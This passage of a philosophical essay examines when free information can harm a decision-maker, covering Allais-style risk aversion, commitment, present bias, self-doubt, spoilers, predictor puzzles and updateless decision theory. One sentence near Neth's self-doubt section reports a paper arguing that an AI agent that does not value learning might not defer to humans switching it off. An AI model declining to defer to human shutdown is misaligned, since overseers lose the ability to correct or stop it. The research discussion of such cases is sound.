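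Before the news, the gamble's 1% risk of getting nothing lowers its value to her by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and the 10% chance of the larger prize raises it by only 0.01. After the news, the risk of getting nothing lowers the value by 0.174, but the chance of the larger prize raises it by 0.826.

Whatever she learns, she will think her choice is at least as good as the million. The value of her best option will be 1.653 with probability 0.11 and 1 with probability 0.89, an average of about 1.07. Good's proof depends on this kind of averaging, but she doesn't value a lottery at the average value of its parts. In Ahmed and Salow's tax comparison, she is like a government that also cares about equality. Such a government may dislike the overall result of choosing state by state, because this ignores inequality between states.

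Only a moderately cautious gambler has this problem. If she raised probabilities to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them, she would gamble both before and after the news. If she raised them to the power of 8, she would keep the million both times. She would not pay to avoid the news in either case.

In Allais's other choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. The gamble is then worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 to her and the safer option 0.11² = 0.0121. She prefers the gamble both before and after the news, so looking does no harm. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes an agent, Frieda, who has the same preferences at the outset but takes the million after learning that the ticket is 11 or lower. Frieda can look safely in the original choice, but looking harms her in this one. Ahmed and Salow show that anyone with Allais preferences who chooses by the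 options still open to her has reason to avoid the observation in at least one of the two choices.

### What commitment does for her

Concealment can't help the gambler, because the lottery pays the same whether or not anyone knows that she has looked. Commitment does help, because if she signs a binding instruction to take the million whatever she learns, she can look and still have an option worth 1. Every policy that takes the million when the ticket is 11 or lower is worth 1, and every policy that takes the gamble then is worth 0.9901. So if she can commit, the information is worth zero to her. Osborne's player could commit and profit from what she knew, but the gambler can only avoid a loss, and she can do that equally well by refusing to look, if refusing costs nothing.

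Equivalence therefore fails here, while Conditionality holds. Her best policy keeps the million, but choosing after the news leads her to the gamble.

Her predictability doesn't cause the loss, because only she predicts her behaviour, and doing so protects her. If she didn't foresee her change of mind, she would look and end up with the gamble.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The economist Peter Hammond illustrated the problem of a foreseeable change of mind with a potential drug addict. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* uses this example to compare three kinds of chooser. The man would most like to take the drug for a while and then stop, and he would rather never start than become addicted. But once he starts, he will prefer to continue. A myopic chooser doesn't take this into account, so he starts and becomes addicted. A sophisticated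 chooser foresees it and never starts. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and sticks to it because he adopted it, so he takes the drug for a while and then stops.

Suppose an announcer will tell the gambler whether the ticket is 11 or lower unless she pays him $5,000. The three approaches have these results:

| Approach | What she does | What she gets | Value beforehand |
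|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Listens, and switches to the gamble if the ticket is 11 or lower | The gamble's payoff | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Pays not to hear, and takes the million | $995,000 on every ticket | 0.995 |
| Resolute | Listens, and takes the million anyway | $1 million on every ticket | 1 |

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that the sophisticated chooser pays for something she could do herself. She ends up with $5,000 less than the resolute chooser whichever ticket the official draws.

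McClennen's chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990) sets out the main objection, that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out. On this view, anyone who tries to be resolute will end up behaving like a myopic chooser, so the sophisticated chooser hasn't wasted her money. According to Ahmed and Salow, Rabinowicz and Buchak reply similarly that the gambler never had the option of hearing the news and keeping the million, because she knew she would switch.

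The objection depends partly on how strong a temptation people can resist. If the gambler learns that the ticket is 11 or lower, keeping the million means giving up an option she now values 0.653 more. Beforehand, she valued the plan's benefit at only 0.0099. People keep some resolutions, but this one would require her to give up a 10/11 chance of $5 million for a small advantage in a lottery she no longer faces.

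The economist Mark Machina gave a reason why she might feel no temptation. His argument is easiest to follow in Howard Raiffa's 1968 version of the lottery, which Lotito also discusses. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8:55 the gambler announces whether she would take the million or the gamble if she drew a white ball. She draws at 9:00. If the ball is orange, she gets a fixed prize, and if it is white, she makes her choice at 9:05. Raiffa thought that neither the orange prize nor when she chooses should affect what she picks.

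Machina disagreed about the orange prize. He wrote that a risk someone has already borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but can still matter. At 9:05 his agent still compares the complete lotteries, including the orange balls that she didn't draw. If the orange prize was $1 million, she compares 1 with 0.9901 and takes the million. If it was nothing, she compares 0.0121 with 0.02 and takes the gamble. She therefore never wants to change her plan, but her choice depends on a prize that she can no longer win. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* calls the standard behind this intuitively implausible.

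Lotito treats Machina's approach and McClennen's as substantially equivalent, but they can differ if the gambler hears the news before she has made any plan. A resolute chooser has no plan to carry out, whereas Machina's agent can still work out what the complete lotteries were worth. An updateless gambler would do the same if she applied her risk weights to her earlier probabilities. She would take the million after hearing the news, without having signed or even planned anything.

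### Whether she has made a mistake

Many arguments that preferences like hers are irrational resemble the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dollar for each of three swaps and ends up with his original computer and $3 less. The gambler likewise pays $5,000 for a million she could have had for nothing.

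Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects money-pump arguments. On his view, as Ahmed and Salow present it, rationality depends on how a person chooses at each moment, and a series of rational choices can still turn out badly. The gambler is rational to pay not to hear the news and, if she hears it anyway, rational to take the gamble. Ahmed and Salow compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

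That comparison is imperfect, because both prisoners regret the result, whereas the gambler's later self is content with her switch. Osborne's game is a closer match. Like Player 2, the earlier self would be better off if accepting the information didn't provoke a reaction, though here the reaction is her own later self's. If Hedden is right, the gambler's problem is that her earlier self can't commit her later self to a choice, even though neither self has made a mistake.

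According to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, whether she has made a mistake depends on whether she cares about lotteries for their own sake or only about the money they may bring her. If she cares about the lotteries themselves, we can't fault her for choosing the one she likes best among those that remain after the news. But by the same reasoning, we couldn't fault someone who loved certainty so much that she preferred a guaranteed small prize to a lottery that paid more on every ticket, a preference that hardly any theory of rational choice permits.

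If she instead cares only about the money, paying the announcer is a mistake, because it leaves her with less on every ticket. But she also has no reason to treat her later preference between lotteries as binding, so she can listen and keep the million. Neither account of what she cares about gives her a reason to stop being cautious. I find this a strong reply to the claim that her preferences must be irrational, though it doesn't show that she would have the willpower to keep the million.

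Some philosophers still blame her preferences. Hammond argued that a rational person who chooses step by step should make the same choices as she would if she settled everything at the start. Given some technical assumptions, a sophisticated chooser can do this in every case only if she maximizes expected utility. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs also argue that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Buchak defends her theory against them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

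Ahmed and Salow argue that calling the gambler irrational for refusing free evidence assumes what it is meant to prove, because cautious people have a reason to worry about evidence that could mislead them. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) had already argued that the gains from good evidence may not make up for this risk. In the lottery, the news misleads the gambler if the ticket is number 1, because she then gives up $1 million and gets nothing. If the ticket is between 2 and 11, the news earns her an extra $4 million. The cautious gambler rejects that trade, though someone who maximizes expected utility accepts it.

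Expected utility theory also has strange consequences. Suppose a person values each extra dollar less than the last and always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Ahmed and Salow point out that, if she maximizes expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

Another response is to describe the outcomes differently. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists this as one of three ways to respond to Allais, along with rejecting expected utility theory and calling the preferences irrational. For example, if getting nothing feels worse after turning down a sure million, the gambler may still be maximizing expected utility. If hearing the news changes how bad getting nothing feels, looking changes the outcomes and isn't free in the narrow sense. But this response doesn't cover a gambler who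 has the same preferences and cares only about money.

If she maximized expected utility, she would take the gamble from the start and have no reason to avoid the news. Being able to commit also removes the loss, but without changing her preferences, so attributing the loss to a lack of commitment power doesn't depend on whether those preferences are rational.

### When the odds are unclear

People can also have reason to refuse free information when they can't settle on a single probability. In Wheeler's example, a woman thinks that Germany's probability of winning the football World Cup could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. She holds a bet that also depends on an upcoming toss of a fair coin. She wins €1 if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't. Otherwise she loses €1. She can pay €0.50 to get out of the bet.

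Before the toss, the bet has an even chance of winning whatever Germany's chances are, so its expected value is €0 and she keeps it. If she sees the coin land heads, it becomes a bet on Germany, and if she sees tails, it becomes a bet against Germany. Either way, her probability of winning widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9, an effect called dilation.

Suppose she follows Γ-maximin, judging each act by its lowest expected value across all the probabilities she considers possible. After seeing the coin, she values the bet at 0.1 × €1 − 0.9 × €1 = −€0.80, so she pays €0.50 to get out of it. She can foresee this, and would pay almost €0.50 not to see the coin. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that people with imprecise probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that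 such people are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and that doing so can avoid dilation.

Commitment removes this loss too. If she commits to keeping the bet however the coin lands, its expected value is €0 whatever the probability of a German win. If she plans to keep it after one result and pay to get out after the other, the lowest expected value is −€0.65. Always paying to get out costs her €0.50. Her best policy is therefore to keep the bet, and seeing the coin does no harm if she sticks to it.

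No single probability would justify both of her later choices, either. She pays after heads because Germany's chances might be as low as 0.1, and after tails because they might be as high as 0.9. This inconsistency makes her decision to pay look worse than the cautious gambler's switch, since the gambler knows the odds and just weighs them differently.

Not every rule for imprecise probabilities requires her to pay. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, favour theories that permit but don't require people to avoid free evidence. For example, a rule might allow any act that is best by at least one of the probabilities she considers possible. After she sees the coin, keeping the bet is best if its chance of winning is above 0.25 and paying is best if it is below, so the rule allows either. She may still want to avoid seeing the coin if she can't be sure which she will choose.

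### A loss that concealment does not remove

Liu describes a game in which one player can get free information that dilates, or widens, her range of probabilities for an important event. Both players follow Γ-maximin. If her opponent knows that she has the information, he expects her to play B and responds with R. She then earns 1.2 or 0.8, depending on which of two things she learns, and would have preferred to remain ignorant.

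Concealment turned the loss into a gain in Osborne's game, but it does not in Liu's. It makes the opponent choose L, as he would against an ignorant player, but the informed player still chooses B whatever she learns. Her payoffs of 1.2 and 0.8 only swap, and she would still rather not have the information. Although her opponent no longer reacts to what she knows, dilation still changes how she evaluates her own acts.

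Liu doesn't discuss commitment, but it would remove this loss. Suppose the player commits to the act she would have chosen without the information, and her opponent doesn't know that she is informed. He plays L, she plays the act he expects, and both get what they would have got if she had never received the information. Her commitment can be secret because he already expects that act. If he knows that she is informed, he must also see the commitment, or he will expect B and play R.

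## A person who expects to misuse what they learn

The cautious gambler avoids free news because she foresees that it will change her choice, even though her attitude to risk stays the same and she makes no errors. Other people distrust their later choices for the more familiar reason that they expect to become less patient or to draw the wrong conclusion from what they learn. They can stay uninformed as a substitute for self-control.

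### A smoker who is better off not knowing her risk

A present-biased person gives extra weight to what happens now. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study such a person, who can consume a good that may harm her later. She can learn about the harm for free, but she can't commit to what she will consume or learn in the future. They show that she may choose to stop learning, which they call strategic ignorance.

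Suppose a woman can smoke a cigarette tomorrow. Smoking it would give her immediate pleasure worth 1 and might cause harm worth 3 much later. The probability of harm is either 1/2 or 1, and she thinks these are equally likely, so she puts it at 3/4 overall. Today she gives tomorrow's pleasure and the later harm equal weight. Tomorrow she will count the pleasure in full and the harm at half.

| Probability of harm, as she believes | Value of smoking by today's judgement | Value by tomorrow's judgement | What she does tomorrow |
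|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (nobody has told her) | −1.25 | −0.125 | Abstains |
| 1/2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Smokes |
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 | Abstains |

If she stays ignorant, she abstains and gets 0. If she finds out, there is an even chance that she learns the risk is 1/2 and smokes, which she judges today to be 0.5 worse than abstaining. The free information therefore leaves her 0.25 worse off on average.

Ramsey's curve for the horse bettor bends only upwards, but the smoker's doesn't. The value she places today on what she will do tomorrow falls steadily from 1 to −1 as the risk she believes in rises from 0 to 2/3. At 2/3 she starts to abstain, and the value jumps to 0. If she believes her risk is 3/4, she abstains, but learning that it is 1/2 leads her to smoke, where the value is negative. *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, which builds on Carrillo and Mariotti's model, finds a similar jump and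 shows that it disappears in people without present bias. Full information is best for them, as it is for anyone who can commit.

A binding promise not to smoke removes the loss, because she can then hear the news and still get 0. Even then, the information is worth nothing to her, since by today's judgement she should abstain at either risk. Without the promise, she would need to hide the news from her future self, and hiding it from other people would make no difference.

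### Staying ignorant when the information is still there

Refusing the information today may not be enough. If she can still look up her risk tomorrow, just before she decides, she will want to. As she will see it then, looking gives her an even chance of learning that a cigarette is worth 0.25 to her, so looking is worth 0.125. Her ignorance protects her only if the offer expires or she has some reason to keep refusing it.

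She can have a reason not to look if she faces the same temptation every day. Suppose there is no known last day, and the harm takes so long to appear that she doesn't learn from it. If she looks today and finds the risk is 1/2, she gains 0.25 from today's cigarette. But she will also smoke on every later day, and she counts each of those cigarettes as a loss of 0.25, because she halves the future loss of 0.5. If she expects more than one further day of smoking, she would rather not look.

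This reasoning works only if she trusts herself not to look later. If she expects to look tomorrow anyway, refusing today would only deprive her of today's pleasure, so she looks now. Her successive selves can therefore settle into either looking or refusing to look. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that, in their model, every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for these selves than the one in which they learn everything. But without a binding promise, she can't ensure that they reach a good equilibrium.

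### A vague warning

People with poor self-control can choose to learn some of the facts without learning all of them. In the single-cigarette example, suppose the smoker's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Today she judges that she should smoke only if the risk is below 1/3, but tomorrow she will smoke if she thinks it is below 2/3.

| What she learns | Average value by today's judgement |
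|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 |
| Her exact risk | 0 |
| Only whether her risk is above 1/3 | 0.167 |
| Her exact risk, after a binding promise to smoke only if it is below 1/3 | 0.167 |

A warning that her risk is above 1/3 makes her expected risk 2/3, which is just enough to make her abstain. If she knew her risk was exactly 1/2, she would smoke. The vague warning works as well as the promise because it groups moderate risks with high ones. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* proves that a warning with a single cut-off is always among the best messages for someone like her.

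A stronger bias makes the warning less useful. If she counted future harm at 40% of its full weight instead of half, she would abstain only if she put her risk at 5/6 or more. To make her abstain, a truthful warning would have to be limited to risks of 2/3 or more, and she would smoke at every risk below that. The warning would be worth 0 on average, compared with −0.208 for knowing her exact risk and 0.167 for the promise. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* describes this as sacrificing people at moderate risk so that the warning stays credible to those at high risk. Its example is alcohol warnings that address pregnant women instead of everyone who ought to drink less.

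People also avoid information so that they can indulge themselves rather than hold back. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories. This led at-risk subjects to eat significantly more. The study explains the choice as a way to overindulge without guilt. Ignorance here served the impatient self, so avoiding information isn't enough to show self-control.

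### Doubting one's own reasoning

Neth considers someone who, unlike the smoker, will keep the same values but can't be sure she will reason correctly. Good's proof assumes she has no such doubt, but Neth argues that everyone should have some. Anyone might have a stroke or take a drug that clouds their thinking, and psychologists have found that people misjudge evidence in predictable ways. If she gave such failures a probability of zero and did conditionalize, nothing she learned could raise that probability.

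In Neth's first example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Someone offers to show her the first toss before she decides. The first toss doesn't affect the second, so if she updates correctly, she will decline the bet whatever she sees.

But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and, after seeing heads, become 90% confident of tails. A bet on tails would then seem worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and she would take it. By her present judgement, it is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50. So looking costs her ε/2 dollars on average, or 5 cents if ε is 10%. Good used expected utility theory to argue for looking, but here the same theory requires her not to look. This is true even if she never commits the fallacy, as long as she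 thinks she might.

The information is useful in Neth's second example. The coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks that whichever side lands first has a 2/3 chance of landing again. She can stake $1 at even money on either side, or she can risk $10 to win $2. After she sees heads, the small bet on heads is worth $0.33 and the large one −$2. If she overreacts to the first toss and becomes more than 90% confident in heads, she will choose the large bet. (Neth sets her mistaken confidence at exactly 90%, where the two bets tie.) If ε is the probability that she overreacts, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse to look if ε is more than 1/7.

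Neth also proves that any amount of self-doubt can make free evidence harmful for some choice. Suppose Ann should be 50% confident of something after seeing the evidence, but might mistakenly become 51% confident. A bet that costs 50.5 cents and pays $1 if it is true will then attract her only if she makes the mistake. The proof assumes that her errors are unrelated to which act is really best, which rules out lucky hunches. It doesn't show that harmful choices are common or that the losses are large. Ann loses only half a cent on average when she takes this bet, and in the second example she should still look at the evidence if ε is below 1/7.

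Neth uses self-doubt to explain some everyday refusals of free information. A patient may worry that she would mistake a random rise in a blood marker for a trend and ask for needless tests. An investor may avoid checking her portfolio every day because she might overreact to small movements. Neth acknowledges that fear of bad news could also explain some of these refusals. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, applies the argument to a model in which AI agents always defer to humans because they are unsure what humans want. An agent that doesn't value learning might not defer.

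Commitment does more for Ann than it did for the smoker who faced only two possible risks. If Ann instructs a broker to stake $1 on whichever side lands first, looking is worth $0.33 to her however likely she is to overreact. Without the broker, an ε of 20% would make looking worth −$0.13. Neth compares her to Odysseus, who knew that the Sirens' song would overpower his judgement. His crew plugged their ears with wax, but he had them tie him to the mast so that he could listen safely.

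### Not knowing what one has learned

Commitment is less useful to the viewer of Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock. Her glance leaves three neighbouring hand positions open and always leads her to pay 60 cents for a losing bet. Her values are stable and she conditionalizes correctly, but she can't tell exactly what her evidence is.

A promise to buy neither bet prevents the loss but doesn't let her profit from what she saw. She would always win by betting on "odd" if the middle position of the three is odd and on "even" if it is even. Ahmed and Salow point out that she would choose this rule if she could make her bet depend on her evidence in any way she liked. But she wouldn't know how to keep a promise to follow it, because she can't tell which position is the middle one. Ann can keep her promise because she sees clearly how the coin landed.

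Somebody else might be able to follow the rule for her. A friend who watched which bet she reached for and bought the other one would make 40 cents every time. A lack of commitment power therefore explains why looking costs her 60 cents, but she fails to make the 40 cents because of a limit on what she knows.

The friend's success also raises a doubt about the example. If the viewer noticed herself reaching for "even", she could infer that the hand was at an odd position and stop. Ahmed and Salow argue that people can act on beliefs without knowing they have them. They compare the viewer to Chrysippus' dog, which comes to three paths, smells that its quarry isn't on two of them, and sets off down the third. The dog acts rationally without knowing anything about its own beliefs.

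They also describe a version in which noticing her own inclination wouldn't help. When the hand is at an odd position, the viewer gets a slightly longer look, enough to read it exactly, but she can't tell whether she has had the extra time. She now favours "odd" wherever the hand is, and she knows beforehand that she will, so she learns nothing new from her inclination. She wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents the other half, so looking costs her 10 cents on average. Here too, a promise to buy neither bet removes the loss.

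### Whether updatelessness helps

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an updateless agent behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make. This would protect the smoker, Ann and the viewer of the clock if each kept the same values and carried out the right policy, but some of them can't do both.

The smoker's values change over time. Suppose that tomorrow, after learning that her risk is 1/2, she asks which policy was best by her original probabilities, but still gives future harm only half its weight. By those values, smoking only if the risk is 1/2 is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average, and always abstaining is worth 0. She smokes, just as she would have if she had updated her probabilities. LessWrong treats this kind of inconsistency as a separate problem, which people could solve by discounting the future exponentially, at a constant rate, because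 that would remove the present bias.

The smoker would abstain tomorrow if she went back to her earlier values as well as her earlier probabilities, but updatelessness doesn't require her to go back to her earlier values. An agent with stable values can follow an old policy because it was the best way to get what she still wants. The smoker won't have that reason tomorrow, because abstaining will serve her new values worse than smoking will. She would need some other reason to put her earlier judgement first, such as a resolute chooser's loyalty to her plan.

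Ann's values don't change, so updatelessness can help her. If she chooses a policy before the first toss and sticks to it, she doesn't have to work out a new probability afterwards, so she can't get it wrong. But a stroke or a drug that would spoil her updating could also make her forget the policy or depart from it. If she has a probability ε of lapsing and taking the large bet, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, as before. She is also at risk if she works out the policy only after seeing the coin, because she must then judge how strongly one head favours another, which is the judgement she doubts. The broker is more reliable, because he will place the small bet even if her reasoning fails.

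Being updateless keeps the person looking at the clock from buying a losing bet, but she still can't follow the rule that would earn her 40 cents, no matter how firmly she intends to.

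## A spoiled play and a predictor who rewards not looking

The smoker, Ann and the viewer of the clock could all have looked safely if they had been able to commit to a good policy. Other people would lose by looking even if they could commit, and their cases are the best evidence that knowledge itself can do harm.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld give the example of a taxi driver who is taking his passengers to a mystery play and threatens to reveal the ending. Suppose the passengers value the play at 10 if they don't know the ending and at 4 if they do. They could go to dinner instead, which is worth 6 to them. If the driver reveals the ending, they will go to dinner and get 6 instead of 10, so they would pay up to 4 for his silence.

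As with Schwarz's spoiled novel, a promise doesn't help. If they had sworn to see the play whatever he told them, they would get 4 instead of 6. Hiding their knowledge from other people doesn't help either, because the actors will perform the same play.

Schwarz explains why Good's proof misses losses like this. The proof uses the value of each act given each possible result. Given that the butler did it, a passenger still expects to enjoy the play, because she can enjoy it whoever the murderer is, as long as she doesn't know. If the driver tells her, she learns both that the butler did it and that she now knows this, and her knowing spoils the play.

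If we include this extra fact in the list of things she might learn, the list is no longer the partition that the proof requires, because nothing on it is true if the driver keeps quiet. Schwarz thinks every realistic case has this feature. Usually this doesn't matter, because nothing the person cares about depends on whether she knows.

### When looking changes the odds

Looking can also make a good outcome less likely. In a toy case of Seidenfeld's, a favoured state has a probability of 0.75 if a person chooses at once, but only 0.60 if she first observes a signal unrelated to it. Suppose one act pays 1 in the favoured state and another pays 1 otherwise. Her best expected payoff is 0.75 if she chooses at once and 0.60 if she looks first, whatever the signal shows, so looking loses her 0.15 in expectation.

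No policy recovers the 0.15. Always backing the favoured state is worth 0.60, always backing the other is worth 0.40, and any policy that follows the signal is worth something in between. The odds here depend only on whether the player looks. Osborne's informed player also faced worse odds because she accepted information, but her opponent responded to her policy, so a visible commitment could reverse his response.

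This is act-state dependence in the act of looking, and how much it matters can depend on her decision theory. If looking causes the drop, as it did when Costello struck the match, she should refuse to look under both CDT and EDT. But looking may be only a symptom, for example of a nervous temperament that makes people both more likely to look and less likely to succeed. She still counts looking as a loss of 0.15 under EDT. Under CDT, looking won't change her temperament, so if she is as likely to look as not, she gives the favoured state a probability of 0.675 and backs it either way, and she loses nothing by looking.

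### A predictor at the window

Schwarz gives an example, called Rain, in which an agent who follows CDT also refuses to look. A woman can take a black box or a white one, and before she chooses she may look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If he expected her to look, he put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If he expected her not to look, he put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The weather is unrelated to what the boxes contain.

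| What she does | Value under CDT, if she starts at even odds | Value under EDT, if the predictor is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look, and takes the white box | $1 | $2 |
| Looks, and takes the black box | $0.50 | $1 |
| Looks, and takes the white box because she promised to | $1 | $0 |

Suppose she follows CDT and thinks it equally likely that the predictor expected her to look and that he expected her not to. She foresees that if she doesn't look, she will conclude that he expected this and take the white box, which by her present probabilities is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If she looks, she will conclude that he expected her to and take the black box, which by the same probabilities is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. She therefore prefers not to look. But if she can bind herself to take the white box, she can look and still expect $1, so under CDT her problem is a lack of commitment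 power.

Under EDT, she treats her own act as evidence of what the predictor did. If he is perfect, not looking is worth $2 and looking is worth at most $1, whatever she has promised to do afterwards. The promise that protected her under CDT is now the worst plan, because a reliable predictor will have left the white box empty. She prefers not to look as long as he does better than chance. If he is right 90% of the time, for example, not looking is worth $1.80 and looking is worth $0.90.

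The commitment diagnosis therefore fits Rain under CDT but not under EDT. Even under CDT the case for it has a weakness, because agents who look and then keep their promise to take the white box will nearly always find it empty. The promise is worth $1 only if she uses her initial even odds, without adjusting them for the evidence her own decision to look provides. Her refusal to look also depends on those odds, since she prefers to look if she thinks the chance that the predictor expected her to look is above two thirds.

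Concealment would help her under either theory. If the predictor wrongly expected her not to look, and she knew this, she could look and then collect $2 from the white box. So the harm depends on his prediction, but only about whether she will look. He doesn't care what she knows about the weather, and she would lose nothing if a neighbour shouted that it was raining. He could equally well reward people for avoiding an act that gives them no information, such as scratching their noses. The rain case is therefore weaker evidence than the spoiled play is that knowledge itself does harm.

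In another of Schwarz's examples, the harm comes from the message. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would take if she had no evidence about them, and puts $1 in that box. Someone who saw where the money went offers her a note naming the right box, which she thinks is 90% likely to be correct. Under CDT, she expects $1 if she doesn't read the note and $0.90 if she does, because she will follow the note instead of the inclination the psychologist predicted. She can avoid this loss by committing to a box before she reads the note and then taking that box whatever the note says.

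### When looking is good news

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, calls an act of looking symptomatic if it is evidence about states it does nothing to cause. One of his examples simplifies a problem by the philosopher Patrick Maher. A black box and a white box each contain a quarter. A woman may bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. Before deciding, she may look in the white box. A Professor Finkelstein left the quarter in the black box heads up if he predicted she would look.

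Suppose he otherwise left it tails up, his predictions are 90% reliable (60% in the original example), and the coin in the white box tells her nothing about the other one. If she follows CDT and starts at even odds, she values the bet at 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25. She foresees that looking would make her 90% confident of heads and lead her to bet, so she refuses to look. Under EDT, looking is worth 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.35 and not looking is worth nothing, so she looks.

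Dziurosz-Serafinowicz defends an amended form of CDT that never forbids looking. It adds a rule called principled ratificationism, which forbids choosing an act if, supposing the person has decided on it, another act would have a higher causal expected utility. He proves, under several assumptions, that symptomatic looking always satisfies this rule. One assumption is that looking doesn't change the value of later outcomes, so the proof doesn't cover the spoiled play.

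In Rain, the rule permits both looking and refusing to look, even though people who look usually leave with half as much money as those who refuse. If the woman supposes that she has decided to look, she thinks the black box contains $1 and the white box nothing, so she has no reason to wish she had decided otherwise. If she supposes that she has decided to refuse, she thinks the white box contains $2, so again she has no reason to wish she had decided otherwise.

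### Whether the information was free

Defenders of Good's theorem can reply that information like this isn't free. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reserve the term "cost-free" for information that leaves the rest of the decision problem unchanged. The driver's information changes it by making the play less enjoyable.

This reply has a justification apart from protecting the theorem. Free information isn't supposed to take away an opportunity, and the driver takes away the passengers' opportunity to watch in suspense. A commenter on Schwarz's essay similarly said that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. If so, the spoiler removes an available act, but Good's proof assumes that the information removes none.

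The reply needs a limit. If doing something with knowledge always counted as a different act from doing it without that knowledge, no act would be available both before and after looking, and the theorem would never apply. Two acts should count as different only if the person cares about the difference for its own sake, as the passengers do.

With that limit, the theorem isn't true by definition. Neither the cautious gambler's news nor Ann's first coin toss has a hidden cost of this kind, yet both women may have reason to refuse the information. The theorem would become true by definition if its defenders inferred a hidden cost whenever somebody was better off not looking. Wheeler's description of Bayesian lore comes close to this. A useful definition of "free" has to let people judge whether information is free before they work out whether they want it.

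Rain is a harder test for such definitions than the play. Skyrms counts information as "really free" when, given an act, a state and a consequence, the result of the experiment makes no difference to utility. Rain meets this condition because a dollar is worth the same to the woman in any weather. Ahmed and Salow require that looking not affect any event on which an act's success depends. Rain meets that condition too, because the predictor filled the boxes beforehand. Her look is free by both standards, but under CDT she still refuses it.

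This counts against Skyrms's conclusion that the theorem holds for CDT. His proof assumes that only the result of the experiment changes her probabilities, but in Rain she also learns from the fact that she looked. A definition that excludes this case must require that looking not even be evidence about the states. The theorem then holds under CDT, as Dziurosz-Serafinowicz notes, but no longer applies to anyone whose decision to look reveals something relevant about them.

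Schwarz states the requirements without relying on the word "free". First, the person's choices must not influence how likely each result is. He says that Rain violates this requirement, but looking doesn't affect the weather, so he is right only if the result includes the fact that she looked. Second, roughly, an act must be as likely to yield a given amount of utility after she learns something as it would have been if the same thing were true and she hadn't learned it. The spoiled novel violates this requirement.

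Stricter definitions of "free" can save the theorem, but they don't support the claim that the losses come from a lack of commitment power. Someone who says that hearing the play's ending isn't free, because it spoils the suspense, accepts that hearing it does harm and that no promise about the rest of the evening would prevent that harm.

### What an updateless agent does

An updateless agent also declines to look in these cases. Her policy covers whether to look as well as what to do afterwards. In Rain, suppose she treats the predictor's forecast as depending on her policy, as proponents of updatelessness generally do. Not looking and taking the white box is then worth $2, while the best policy that includes looking is worth $1. Not looking is worth 0.75 and looking 0.60 in Seidenfeld's toy case, and the values are 10 and 6 in the taxi case. Updatelessness keeps her from misusing what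 she learns, but in these cases looking would leave her worse off even if she used the information perfectly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop this approach, denies that updateless agents are afraid of information. He argues that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody is specifically punishing her for having learned something. He adds that the punisher should lose by punishing her, because nobody should be able to gain from doing that.

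Rain fits this exception only loosely. The predictor penalizes looking, whatever she learns from it. He pays $2 to someone who doesn't look and at most $1 to someone who does, so she can't make the arrangement unprofitable for him by looking anyway.

The taxi driver is easier to discourage if he wants a bigger tip. If he can tell that his passengers never pay for silence, he gains nothing by threatening to reveal the ending, and revealing it will probably lose him the tip. An updateless passenger could follow that policy without signing anything. The policy could keep her from hearing the ending, but it wouldn't help her once she had heard it.

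The passenger's policy wouldn't stop a driver who enjoys spoiling plays, or a friend who accidentally reveals the ending. The friend isn't punishing her, so Yudkowsky's exception doesn't cover this case. He was mainly concerned with the harm people suffer when new information makes them depart from a plan they would have endorsed earlier. The passenger can act as her earlier self would have wanted and still find the play dull because she knows the ending.

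## Looking into the box in Newcomb's problem

The predictor in Rain pays people for not looking. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't care whether people look, but he tries to predict how they will act on what they learn.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman faces an opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. She can take only the opaque box (one-box) or take both (two-box). A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. He is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

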